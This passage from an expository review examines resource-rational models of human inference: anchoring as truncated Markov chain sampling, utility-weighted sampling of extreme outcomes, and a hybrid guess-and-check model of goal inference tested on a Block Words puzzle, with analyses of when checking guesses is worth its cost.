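Samples in this analysis are exact, independent draws from the posterior. Vul and colleagues expect each one to be rather slow to produce, which lowers the ratio of action time to sampling time and favours drawing fewer. But the observer of the blocks has to weight proposals instead, and a single weighted proposal is no better than a guess drawn from the proposal distribution alone, so the argument for stopping at one sample no longer holds.

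The analysis also assumes that every sample takes the same time. Time the observer first spends understanding the situation has the same effect as a longer action. With a ratio of 5 and a preparation that takes as long as ten samples, the effective ratio is 15, and the best number of samples rises from one to three (when an error loses as much as a success gains). Reusing samples has a similar effect. Vul and colleagues point out that an abstract hypothesis, such as a rule for sorting objects, can guide many decisions, so each sample takes less time per decision. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) models consumers who draw a few samples at such an abstract level, from their beliefs about what holds across many choices. By contrast, effort, a changing world and a faulty model of the world all make extra samples less worthwhile.

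Finally, the reward rate assumes a queue of similar decisions. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best number of samples, which depends only on relative rewards. But a single important decision among ordinary ones deserves more samples. In the invented case with a ratio of 5, the observer earns 500 points an hour, or about 0.056 points in the time one sample takes, so a decision with ten times the usual stakes deserves seven samples. Vul and colleagues find signs that people do sample more when more is at stake. They also note that people seem to use many more samples when they perceive, move or give graded estimates, and they don't claim that all judgments rest on a few.

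### Starting from an anchor

An observer who can't draw from the posterior directly can approach it step by step. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, studies a standard method for doing this, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from an initial guess and repeatedly proposes a random change to it. The algorithm always accepts a change to a more probable hypothesis, and accepts a change to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's posterior probability divided by the old one's. The sum in Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio. In the long run, each hypothesis appears in the chain of guesses in proportion to its posterior probability.

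Suppose the observer of the blocks starts from "make" and at each step considers one of the other three words at random. After t steps the chance that the chain is at "take" is

0.727 × (1 − 0.54^t),

which is 0.33 after one step, 0.51 after two and 0.69 after five. An observer who stops after two steps still answers "make" 13 per cent of the time, more than twice its posterior probability.

The early steps of a chain are biased towards its starting point, so statisticians usually discard them. Producing one exact sample this way can take thousands of steps. Lieder and colleagues ask when a person should stop if each step has a time cost. The bias shrinks by a roughly constant factor r at each step, while the total time cost grows steadily, so it is best to stop early. Over a wide range of time costs, the best stopping point is about ten steps or fewer.

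This offers an explanation of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started from. Asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun, many people start from 365 days and adjust upwards too little. The true figure is 687 days, a distance of 322. If r is 0.8 and a step costs as much as an error of 10 days (both figures are invented), the total cost is

322 × 0.8^t + 10 × t.

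The combined cost of error and thinking is lowest at nine steps, when the average answer is about 644 days, 43 too few. Removing that bias would take more thinking than it is worth. In this approximation, the remaining bias is close to the cost of a step divided by ln(1/r) wherever the person starts, because a more distant anchor justifies more steps.

With one free parameter, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with people's average adjustments for six such quantities. When people also had to remember a string of eight letters, the estimated cost per step rose from 0.18 to 0.31, as expected if the load left less capacity for adjusting. In two later experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and colleagues, 2017) adds that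 any method with quickly diminishing returns would produce similar biases, so the explanation doesn't require the brain to use this particular algorithm.

Anchoring harms choices less than it harms estimates. Lieder and colleagues show that a biased probability does almost no harm to yes-or-no predictions unless the bias moves it across one half.

### Rare outcomes that matter

Overlooking an improbable hypothesis does little harm when all mistakes are equally bad. In Russian roulette, though, one outcome in six is fatal, and a player who imagines a single outcome will usually imagine surviving. Vul and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that people might sample high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants.

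In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu give survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of −10⁹. A person who simulates outcomes in their true proportions needs 51 samples to refuse the game 99.99 per cent of the time. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, such a person needs almost 700,000 samples to have a 50 per cent chance of simulating it at least once.

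Their alternative, utility-weighted sampling, is a form of importance sampling. They look for the sampling distribution that minimises the variance of the estimated expected utility. That distribution draws each outcome o with a probability proportional to

P(o) × |u(o) − the expected utility|,

where u(o) is the outcome's utility. Importance weights then correct for drawing extreme outcomes too often. Using the formula exactly would require the expected utility, which is what the observer wants to estimate, so the model substitutes the average of past outcomes, or zero.

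In Russian roulette, one sample drawn this way is death more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The estimate is six times too bleak, but the decision is right. The method also helps with attractive gambles. Suppose a ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning $99 and otherwise loses $1, and the alternative is a sure $1. The ticket is worth $9 on average, yet someone who imagines one outcome, drawn according to the true probabilities, will refuse it nine times in ten. If they instead sample outcomes in proportion to probability times the size of the difference between the two options' payoffs, the win comes to mind 84 per cent of the time.

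The same reasoning applies to inferring someone's goals. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a stranger with a ladder is a burglar, and that missing a burglar would be 200 times as bad as any other mistake. An onlooker who draws three samples from the posterior will overlook the possibility 94 per cent of the time. An onlooker who also weights each goal by how bad it would be to miss it will think of burglary on the first draw about 80 per cent of the time.

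Lieder and colleagues tested the theory by asking people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they overestimated its frequency (rank correlation 0.46), and they overestimated murder by a factor of 159. Lieder and colleagues propose that extreme experiences leave stronger memory traces and so come to mind more easily. This mechanism doesn't protect people against disasters they have never experienced or heard of, because those have left no trace to recall.

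## Proposing goals and checking them by inverse planning

An observer watching a stranger stack blocks can't sample directly from the posterior over the stranger's goals. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a model that generates guesses about the goal from surface cues, then uses inverse planning to discard those that explain the stranger's actions poorly. They call it open-ended Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It is referred to here as "the hybrid" because it combines guessing with checking.

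### An agent with a short plan

In the hybrid, the observer imagines an agent who has a goal, keeps a plan for reaching it, and chooses actions that more or less follow the plan.

Earlier models computed the best action in every possible state for every goal, and even a Block Words puzzle with five candidate words has about 100,000 states. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided this exhaustive computation with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), from which the hybrid was later developed. SIPS models an agent that explores a limited number of states, acts on the resulting partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or no longer fits the situation.

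Agents who plan this way make familiar mistakes. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people a maze in which a red gem lay behind two locked doors. The agent used up a key on the first door instead of collecting two other keys, and got stuck at the second. People recognised that the agent was after the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would fail. A model that assumes limited planning made the same inference. A model that assumes agents plan perfectly but occasionally take a wrong step shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key.

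Both studies also used Block Words, but they gave the observer a list of five words. Alanqary and colleagues write that they leave aside how people come up with the candidates. Their algorithm needed 100 samples for each of the five words because each sample had its own randomly generated plan.

The hybrid randomizes the choice of action instead of the planning. For a given goal and history, its imagined planner always produces the same estimates of how many more actions each option would take, using at most 100 search steps each time it plans. The agent then picks an action at random, with probabilities given by the formula with β. One simulation per word is therefore enough to compute the probability of the observed actions under that word.

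### Guess, weigh and discard

The observer holds at most N goals, each with a weight, and goes through the same cycle after every action:

1. Draw N new goals from a proposal that depends only on the latest action and the present arrangement of the blocks.
2. For each new goal, simulate the agent's planning from the first action up to the present.
3. Give each new goal an importance weight, with the probability of all the actions so far as the likelihood.
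4. For each goal already held, simulate the planning for the latest action only, and multiply the goal's weight by the probability of that action.
5. Resample N goals from the combined pool of old and new ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
6. Merge identical goals and add up their weights.

The last three steps are the same as in any particle filter. The hybrid adds a new batch of guessed goals at every action, and each guess has to account for everything the agent has done so far.

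Simulating the whole history for each new guess takes more work as the episode goes on. With N = 2 and ten actions, the new guesses require 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110 simulated actions, and updating the old ones requires 18 more. At 100 search steps per simulated action, that is at most 12,800 steps, compared with 800,000 for exact inference over 800 words. In practice, the hybrid takes fewer than 12,800 steps because it reuses earlier calculations.

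Proposing goals relies on knowing which subgoals go together. Someone who has boiled a kettle probably wants tea, and someone who has stacked n on g may well be spelling "song". In Block Words the subgoals are partial words, and a statistical model of English letter sequences completes them. Drawing a completion is quick and takes about the same time however many words there are.

A stack of blocks usually contains several partial words, so the proposal has to choose one to complete. It starts with the tower the agent just added to, and completes it if it resembles part of a word more than a random tower of the same height would. Otherwise, it assumes the agent moved a block to reach one underneath, and searches for a word that uses one of the uncovered blocks. If that fails too, it picks any tower, favouring word-like ones, and completes that.

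Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the cycle with the word "pink". The agent puts i on a tower that reads "nk", and the proposal generates "pink". Every move so far is sensible for an agent spelling that word, so "pink" stays in the set. Then the agent puts t on p. Because the tower still reads "ink", p is still a likely completion and the proposal may well generate "pink" again, even though an agent spelling "pink" would have picked up p.

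The formula with β shows how much this matters. Suppose t was standing on the table, each action has a cost of 1 and the planner's estimates are accurate. An agent who wants p wastes two actions by picking up t, because it has to lift t and put it down again. Putting t on p instead of back on the table wastes two more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use β = 1, so each of these choices is e⁻², or 0.14, times as probable as the efficient one, and the two together are 0.018 times as probable. "Pink" therefore becomes about fifty times less probable relative to a word for which both moves make sense, such as one that requires p to be out of the way, and it will almost certainly disappear at the next resampling. If the proposal generates it again later, step 3 applies the same penalty.

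### The Block Words experiment

To find out whether people reason like this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios and recruited 100 people in the United States online. Each participant played eight scenarios, so 50 people saw each one. An animation paused every few actions, and each time the participants typed in any words they thought likely and deleted any that no longer seemed likely. They had no list to choose from, and each scenario's blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words.

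Participants earned $15 an hour, plus the bonus described earlier, which shrank as their list of guesses grew. The researchers assigned each word in a list of n words a probability of 1/n. A short list therefore looks the same as a confident belief, and a participant who listed only the most likely word to protect the bonus would appear certain of it.

The scenarios fell into four groups:

- In bottom-up friendly scenarios, the agent stacks the letters more or less in order, so completing a visible tower is usually good enough.
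- In scenarios with irrational alternatives, some of the obvious completions would make the agent's moves wasteful, as "pink" does.
- In garden paths, the first few moves suggest a plausible word, but they turn out to be only a means to spelling another.
- In scenarios with uncommon words, the goal is a longer or rarer word: "aft", "chump", "wizard" or "banish".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 responses, treating them as failures to follow the instructions. In 36 of them the participant never updated the guesses, and in 139 the participant added guesses but never removed any. Some of the 139 may instead have come from people who understood the task but didn't discard old hypotheses. If so, excluding them makes people look more like a model that discards hypotheses.

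### How closely the models match people

The comparison needs a measure of how similar two sets of probabilities are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the intersection over union. For each word, take the smaller of the two probabilities and the larger, and then calculate

overlap = (sum of the smaller probabilities) ÷ (sum of the larger probabilities).

The overlap is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have no word in common. In the earlier four-word example, the posterior and the proposal have an overlap of 0.59 ÷ 1.41, or 0.42. The researchers preferred this measure to the usual correlation coefficient because most of the hundreds of words have a probability near zero for both people and models, and matching on those words raises a model's correlation.

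They compared each model's average answer with people's average answer. They also repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the halves with each other.

| Scenarios | People with people | Hybrid, N = 2 | Exact inference | Proposal-only guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Bottom-up friendly | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
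| Irrational alternatives | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Garden paths | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Uncommon words | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.32 |

The ranges cover 2 to 50 samples. With the same numbers of samples, the hybrid's overall overlap stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 and was highest with two samples.

The hybrid has the largest overlap in every group, and its lead is widest where some guesses are irrational, as expected if people check their guesses. But all the differences are small, and the hybrid closes only about a third of the gap between exact inference and the agreement among people. The hybrid's true shortfall may be larger, because each half of the participants gives a noisier average than the whole group, so a perfect model of the average answer would probably score above 0.44.

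Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the hybrid is also closer to people on three other measures. This is clear for correlation, where the hybrid with two samples reaches 0.79, exact inference 0.77 and proposal-only guessing at most 0.74. It is less clear for total variation distance, which is smaller when two sets of probabilities are more alike. The hybrid with two samples is again closest to people, at 0.466, but with 50 samples proposal-only guessing is slightly closer than the hybrid, at 0.475 against 0.482.

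The best evidence that people do inverse planning is their accuracy, the probability they gave to the true word. Over all scenarios, people averaged 0.139, no better than proposal-only guessing (0.132 to 0.141). In scenarios where some guesses were irrational, people averaged 0.179, compared with 0.134 to 0.159 for proposal-only guessing and 0.194 for exact inference. People therefore seem to have used some, but not all, of the information in the agent's choices.

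Answers also varied between people about as much as the hybrid's varied between runs with N = 2. This supports sampling less than it seems to, because people's answers vary for other reasons too. Seventeen of the participants played word games daily and 20 almost never did, so some must have known words that others didn't. To separate such differences from sampling noise, the researchers would have to give the same person the same scenario more than once.

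### Garden paths and "chump"

In one garden path, the agent was spelling "mother", but its early moves suggested "tom", "atom" and "custom". After eight actions people still put "atom" first and kept "custom" on their lists. The hybrid with two samples did the same, giving both words a high weight. Proposal-only guessing keeps no earlier guesses, so it had already dropped both words and proposed completions of the newest tower, such as "her" and "other". The overlap with people at this pause was 0.43 for the hybrid, 0.25 for exact inference and 0.23 for proposal-only guessing.

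Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed these scenarios to produce inferences that exact Bayesian reasoning should avoid, but on average it didn't avoid them. Exact inference also ranked "tom", "atom" and "custom" highest after eight actions. Its average accuracy over all the garden paths was 0.109, compared with 0.112 for people and 0.138 to 0.152 for proposal-only guessing. One likely reason is that accuracy is averaged over all the pauses, and exact inference spreads its probability over many words early in an episode.

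A small sample can miss the right word, as in the "chump" scenario. The researchers chose the moves so that "jump" and "hump" would seem likely, and most people didn't think of "chump" until the last pause, after 12 actions. The hybrid and proposal-only guessing with two samples also largely missed it until then. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability after ten actions, although it is a rare word with a low prior. A sampler can't give the word any probability until the proposal suggests it. If each proposal had a 1 in 50 chance of being "chump", an observer who made two proposals after each of the 12 actions would miss it 62 per cent of the time.

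In other scenarios people differed from all the models. At one pause while the agent was spelling "drains", people listed short words such as "bins", "pins" and "pans". The hybrid and exact inference favoured "trains" and "drains", and proposal-only guessing produced words ending in p, such as "trip", because the agent had just built on the p block. No method had an overlap above 0.15 with people at that pause, while the two halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.48 with each other.

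In the scenario where the agent puts m on f, the goal word was "stake". At that move, the overlap between proposal-only guesses and people's guesses fell from 0.56 to 0.17, while the hybrid's overlap fell only from 0.62 to 0.50. By the last pause, people ranked "stake" first, but all three models still ranked "take" first, so people's method, whatever it was, worked better than the models' at that point.

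### Accuracy, spread and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treated the hybrid as a practical tool and timed it on a laptop. The table gives their results with the faster of two planners. The standard deviation measures how much the probability given to the true word varies between runs.

| Method | Samples | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation | Seconds per action |
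|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | none | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 0.171 | 0.140 | 0.16 |
| Hybrid | 10 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
| Hybrid | 20 | 0.173 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Proposal-only guessing | 2 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.0004 |
| Proposal-only guessing | 50 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

The hybrid with two samples is about 90 times as fast as exact inference, and proposal-only guessing is 200 times as fast as that hybrid. With 25 times as many samples, the hybrid is only 12 times slower, partly because more of the samples are duplicates.

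More samples hardly change the hybrid's average accuracy, but they do make its answers steadier. If the standard deviation falls as 1/√N, then starting from 0.218 at two samples it should be

0.218 × √(2/N),

which gives 0.138 for 5 samples, 0.097 for 10, 0.069 for 20 and 0.044 for 50. The measured values are 0.140, 0.095, 0.069 and 0.049. This is the same square-root rule that holds for independent draws from a posterior, although the hybrid's draws are neither independent nor from the posterior. The spread at two samples is larger than the average itself, so in a single run the hybrid with N = 2 may be nearly certain of the true word or may give it no probability at all.

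The slower planner searches in the directions that look most promising and replans after every action instead of every second one, which raises the average. Exact inference rises from 0.153 to 0.186 but takes 38 seconds per action. The hybrid rises to between 0.186 and 0.204 and takes 0.3 to 4.7 seconds per action. An observer should therefore plan more carefully for each candidate word to be right more often on average, and consider more words to avoid unlucky answers.

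All these accuracies are low compared with those of SIPS, the earlier method. When SIPS had five words to choose from, it gave the true one a probability of 0.90 three-quarters of the way through an episode. The open-ended figures are lower partly because they include the early pauses, when there is little evidence, but most of the difference must come from having hundreds of candidates.

### How sampling can outscore exact inference

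With 10, 20 or 50 samples, the hybrid gives the true word a higher average probability than exact inference does, both in the table and in the paper's main results. With two samples, a lead is doubtful because the table shows one of 0.024 but the main results show a tie at 0.153. Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, describes the hybrid more cautiously, as matching the accuracy of exact inference.

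Accuracy here is a linear payoff, so an unbiased sampler is on average as accurate as exact inference. The hybrid's higher accuracy must therefore come from a bias that happens to favour the truth.

The hybrid is biased partly because it leaves out some words. Exact inference gives a little probability to each of hundreds of words that nobody would guess from the towers. If those words hold 30 per cent of the posterior and the hybrid never proposes them, the probability of a true word with an exact posterior of 0.15 rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.7, or 0.21. When the true word is itself missing, the hybrid gives it zero probability, which lowers the average, but this is uncommon if the proposal is good.

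The importance weights seem to be another source of error. Several towers may lead to the same word, so the exact probability of proposing it is a sum over all of them. The hybrid instead calculates the weight by dividing by the probability of the word given the one tower that suggested it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues justify this with a result that the weights are right on average, but the result requires that every tower the proposal might pick could lead to the word. That condition fails here, since "tom", for example, can't be completed to "mother". When some towers can't lead to a word, its average weight is the correct weight multiplied by the chance of picking a tower that can. If the proposal picks "ink" nine times in ten and "ma" otherwise, "pink" gets on average 90 per cent of its correct weight and "mat" gets 10 per cent. Taking more samples doesn't correct this, which may help explain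 why the hybrid's average shows no sign of falling towards 0.153 even at 50 samples.

A tilt of this kind can make the hybrid better than either of its parts. Suppose that exact inference gives 0.4 to the true word, 0.4 to a rival that fits the agent's moves but not the latest tower, and 0.2 to one that fits the tower but not the moves. If the hybrid multiplies these by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the true word's share becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.66, or 0.55. Proposal-only guessing, which ignores the moves, might give the true word and the third word 0.45 each. (All these numbers are invented.)

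A tilt towards the towers helps because the model of the agent is imperfect. With a perfect model, it would count the same evidence twice. The researchers wrote the scenarios by hand, so the agent in the animations doesn't follow the model's assumptions. With β = 1, the modelled agent is fairly erratic and chooses an action that wastes two steps 14 per cent as often as an efficient one. The model's planner also looks only a short way ahead. If the agent in the animations is more purposeful than the modelled one, exact inference gives its moves too little weight, and a tilt towards the word it is visibly building partly corrects this. With the better planner, the hybrid's lead over exact inference shrinks from 0.018–0.025 to 0–0.018, which fits this explanation.

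The accuracy of SIPS, the earlier method, also depended on its model of the agent. It ranked the true word first 87 per cent of the time when the moves came from an agent that matched its assumptions, and 73 per cent of the time when they came from five people. The loss was fairly modest in this test, which used a list of five words.

The hybrid's lead also depends on the payoff. Under the curved payoff considered earlier, 1 − (1 − q)², an observer's average payoff falls by the variance of the estimate, which is about 0.048 for two samples. A rise of 0.024 in the average probability raises the payoff by at most twice that amount, so the variance would roughly cancel the gain. With 20 samples the variance is only 0.005, and the hybrid would keep most of its lead.

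### Limits of the evidence

The researchers fitted the model's parameters to people's answers. Using exact inference, they tried 700 combinations of settings for the agent model and the prior, varying β, the planning budget, how often the agent replans, the style of search and how much more probable common words are than rare ones. Using exact inference here, if anything, favours it in the later comparison. They then used the hybrid to fit the letter model, the choice of tower and the number of samples, and compared the methods on the same participants' answers. The second round of fitting gave the hybrid some extra freedom, and the paper doesn't test it on new scenarios.

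Some of the fitted choices matter more than the method of inference. When the prior followed the raw frequencies of English words, exact inference had an overlap of only 0.19 with people. Flattening the frequencies raised this to 0.31, a gain more than twice as large as that from switching to the hybrid. People evidently don't expect the goals in a word game to follow everyday usage. Increasing the planning budget fivefold raised the overlap of exact inference only to 0.32. The better planner made the models more accurate but slightly less like people, which suggests that people don't imagine the agent's search in much detail.

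*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) also builds its model on SIPS, but it sets every parameter in advance and keeps the same values through four experiments. Its task has few combinations of goal and belief, so the model could use exact inference, with one sample for each combination. A similar test of the hybrid would fix its parameters on one set of scenarios and predict people's answers on another.

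The proposal matters as much as the checking. When the proposal completed a random tower instead of the latest one, guessing from the proposal alone gave the true word a probability of only about 0.07. Inverse planning with five or more samples raised this to about 0.16, so checking can partly make up for a poor proposal. But it didn't fully restore the resemblance to people, as the overlap was 0.29 to 0.32, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 with the full proposal.

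In garden paths, people also hold on to their first guesses for longer than the hybrid does with many samples, because the hybrid looks for new goals after every action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people instead decide when to look for new guesses, and that they may forget the agent's older moves, which would make them less accurate but save effort.

This evidence all comes from one word game, where English spelling provides an unusually good proposal. Other recent work covers only parts of the problem. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* reports a correlation of 0.88 between its model's judgments and those of 60 people who inferred a builder's goals and actions, but each goal question offered two answers, so participants did not have to come up with goals themselves. *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate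 thesis, uses a cooking task and finds that people's predictions correlate with those of Bayesian models.

Extending the hybrid beyond spelling requires a more general source of guesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to extract the statistics of subgoals from large language models. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model directly in an AI system that answers questions about what people believe and want. The language model proposes a small set of hypotheses, and the system drops those that make the observations unlikely and weighs the rest by Bayesian inverse planning. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) applies a similar method to everyday social situations. It uses language models to generate the alternatives, without committing to any account of how people come up with them.

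## When checking a guess is worth its cost

An observer can guess from surface cues with very little computation. Checking the guess by inverse planning takes more computation, which is worthwhile only if it improves the answer enough.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that a right answer earns R, that checking a word costs c, and that thinking of a word costs nothing. An observer who names the first word that comes to mind is right with probability A₀, and so earns R × A₀ on average. A second observer draws n words from the same proposal, checks each one and names the word with the highest posterior probability. (The product of prior and likelihood is enough to rank the words.) If this observer is right with probability Aₙ, the net reward is R × Aₙ − n × c. Checking pays when

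R × (Aₙ − A₀) > n × c.

Dividing both sides by R × n gives

c ÷ R < (Aₙ − A₀) ÷ n.

The left side is the cost ratio, and the right side is the gain in accuracy per check.

Checking a guess improves accuracy only when it changes the answer, so the expected gain is the chance of a change multiplied by the average improvement when one occurs. A single check is useless unless the observer is ready to think of another word.

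### Pricing the four-word example

Let R be 1 in the case where the agent puts m on f. The proposal suggests "take", "make", "fake" and "lake" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their posterior probabilities are 0.727, 0.055, 0.036 and 0.182. One unchecked guess is right with probability

0.4 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.055 + 0.2 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 0.182 = 0.33.

With two checked draws, the observer answers "take" if either draw is "take", which has probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Otherwise the observer answers "lake" if either draw is "lake" (0.11), failing that "make" (0.21), and "fake" only if both draws are "fake" (0.04). Weighting these probabilities by the posterior gives a 0.50 chance of being right. The second draw changes the answer 35 per cent of the time, and when it does, the chance of being right rises by 0.47 on average.

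| Method | Checks | Chance of being right | Gain over one guess | Break-even cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked guess | 0 | 0.33 | none | none |
| Best of two draws | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| Best of three draws | 3 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.087 |
| Best of four draws | 4 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.079 |
| All four words | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.099 |

The observer should check all four words if a check costs less than 0.099, and guess if it costs more. Sampling is never the best choice here. Four draws cost as much as checking all four words, but they do worse because they often repeat a word.

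An observer could also think of a few hundred words without checking any and name the one that came up most often. That word would be "take", which is right 73 per cent of the time. But this works only because "take" happens to be the most probable word under both the proposal and the posterior, which would not be the case if the priors of "take" and "make" were swapped.

### Four hundred more words

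Suppose the blocks could also spell 400 other words, which together hold 1 per cent of the posterior and never come to mind. An observer who enumerates has to check 404 words and is right 72 per cent of the time. The gain over guessing is still 0.39, but it is now spread over 404 checks, so the break-even cost falls from 0.099 to just under 0.001. The break-even cost for the best of three draws falls only from 0.087 to 0.086.

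If each check costs 0.01, enumeration costs 4.04, which is more than the maximum reward of 1. Seven checked draws cost 0.07 and leave a net reward of 0.63. Sampling still does better when each check costs a millionth of the reward. Enumeration then costs 0.0004, while 24 draws lose about 0.00003, counting both the checks and the small chance of missing "take".

Enumeration does worse than sampling because it evaluates every word on the list, however improbable. Each extra draw cuts the chance of missing "take" by 40 per cent, however long the list is. This advantage depends on a proposal distribution that produces the best word fairly often. If "take" came up once in 100 draws on average, the observer would need 69 draws for an even chance of drawing it.

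### What moves the threshold

The value of checking depends on how far the surface cues mislead, but not in a simple way. In the table, the four-word posterior stays the same and only the proposal changes. Each draw requires one check, and the last column gives the highest cost per check at which some number of checked draws still beats a guess.

| Probability of proposing take, make, fake, lake | One unchecked guess is right | Highest worthwhile cost per check |
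|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.05, 0.04, 0.18 (same as the posterior) | 0.57 | 0.060, with two draws |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.087, with three draws |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.047, with four draws |

Checking a guess is most worthwhile when the cues are neither good nor very bad, because the first guess is often wrong but a better one soon comes to mind. When the cues are good, there is little to correct. When they are very bad, most checks compare one poor word with another.

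Block Words shows the first half of this pattern. With the full proposal, inverse planning with two samples gave the true word a probability only about 0.01 to 0.02 higher than guessing did. The gain was 0.048 when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a cruder proposal that completed a random tower.

The cost of a check depends on how much planning the observer has to simulate. A word that first comes to mind after ten moves needs ten times as much simulation as one that comes to mind after the first. More careful planning also raises the price. With two samples, the faster planner takes 0.08 seconds per action and does 0.032 better than guessing. The slower one takes four times as long and adds another 0.009, so the extra time buys less than a tenth as much accuracy per second. (Differences this small may be partly noise.)

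The cost threshold rises in proportion to the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 10 instead of 1, taking the best of three draws is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.87 per check.

An observer who remembers earlier checks needs to check each word only once, and needs no checks if every draw gives the same word. Four draws then need 2.5 checks on average instead of 4, which raises the break-even cost from 0.079 to 0.125. The break-even cost for enumeration is 0.099, so at costs between 0.099 and 0.125 sampling is worthwhile and enumeration is not, even with only four words.

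Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm similarly saves effort over time by reusing earlier calculations. This keeps its work close to proportional to the number of moves, even though each new guess has to be checked against the whole history. A variant that forgets old moves could guarantee proportional growth.

### Net reward in Block Words

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' net-reward analysis, the hybrid of guessing and checking beat exact inference. Proposal-only guessing can be a better use of resources than the hybrid if the cost of inverse planning is high enough, but they report a large range of cost ratios at which checking is worthwhile. The cost ratio refers to the cost of a sample, not of a single check.

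Their average accuracies allow a rough estimate of where that range ends. Ten samples are better than two while each costs less than 0.375 per cent of the reward, as calculated earlier. Two samples have an accuracy of 0.153, compared with 0.132 to 0.141 for guessing from the proposal alone. If proposals are free, two samples are therefore better than guessing until each costs somewhere between 0.6 and 1 per cent of the reward. Above that, guessing is best. Exact inference is no more accurate than two samples, so it is the worse choice at any cost above zero.

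A sample here includes many checks. With two samples and ten actions, the hybrid proposes and checks up to 20 words, so checking is worthwhile only if each check costs less than about 0.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 8.7 per cent in the four-word example. The limit is lower mainly because surface cues did nearly as well as the hybrid in Block Words, averaged over all the scenarios.

### Did participants find checking worthwhile?

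In the scenarios where some obvious guesses were irrational, participants earned more than any version of proposal-only guessing did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that people find inverse planning worthwhile. The result is good evidence that people do some inverse planning, but weaker evidence that it is worth the effort.

The comparison concerns reward before subtracting any cost. Participants' accuracy in those scenarios was 0.179, against 0.134 to 0.159 for guessing. Because the bonus was 10 cents divided by the number of guesses, the difference is worth 0.2 to 0.45 cents per paid set of guesses. Participants also earned $15 an hour, or about 0.42 cents a second. At that rate, checking is worth the time only if it takes less than about a second. It might be that fast, but the experiment did not measure how long checking took.

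Participants also couldn't tell in advance which scenarios would contain misleading cues, and across all scenarios they were no more accurate than proposal-only guessing. Checking every guess would have taken extra thinking in every scenario but helped only in some.

The best comparison would be with the same people when they don't check, because the model's proposals come from a statistical model of English spelling, and people may know fewer words or think of different ones. If people's unchecked guesses are worse than the model's, these figures underestimate how much checking helped them. The excluded responses also matter, because some participants who never removed a guess may have decided that checking old guesses wasn't worth the trouble.

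Changing the stakes, or the difficulty of planning, would be a more direct test.

### Deciding whether to check

To apply the break-even condition exactly, the observer needs to know how much checking would improve the answer. That depends on the posterior, which the observer can find only by checking. Estimating the improvement also takes computation, and so does deciding whether to estimate it. If every decision about thinking required an earlier decision of the same kind, the observer would never start checking.

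In practice, the amount at stake limits the regress. Suppose three checks raise accuracy by 0.26 in half of all situations and don't help in the other half, and each check costs 0.05. An observer who always makes three checks gains 0.13 on average at a cost of 0.15, for a net loss of 0.02. An observer who could tell the two kinds of situation apart would check only when it helps, for an average net gain of 0.055. Telling them apart is therefore worth at most 0.055, about the cost of one check. This limit covers all further deliberation about whether to check, so an observer who can't classify situations for less than that should guess without checking.

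The observer could follow a simple rule, such as thinking of two words and checking them only if they differ. In the four-word example, the two words are the same 30 per cent of the time, and checking is then useless. Skipping those checks loses no accuracy and raises the break-even cost for two draws from 0.083 to 0.118.

People can also learn rules from experience about when to check a guess. Someone who remembers how often checking changed the answer in word games, or when watching neighbours, can use that memory with almost no effort, and the effort of learning is spread over every later use. But such a rule can fail in a new setting. The learner also has to check occasionally when the rule is not to, or they will never correct a rule that has become outdated.

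*AutoToM*, the AI system that answers questions about what people believe and want, uses a fixed rule of this kind. It starts with a simple model of the person's mind and scores it by

−(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden mental variables in the model).

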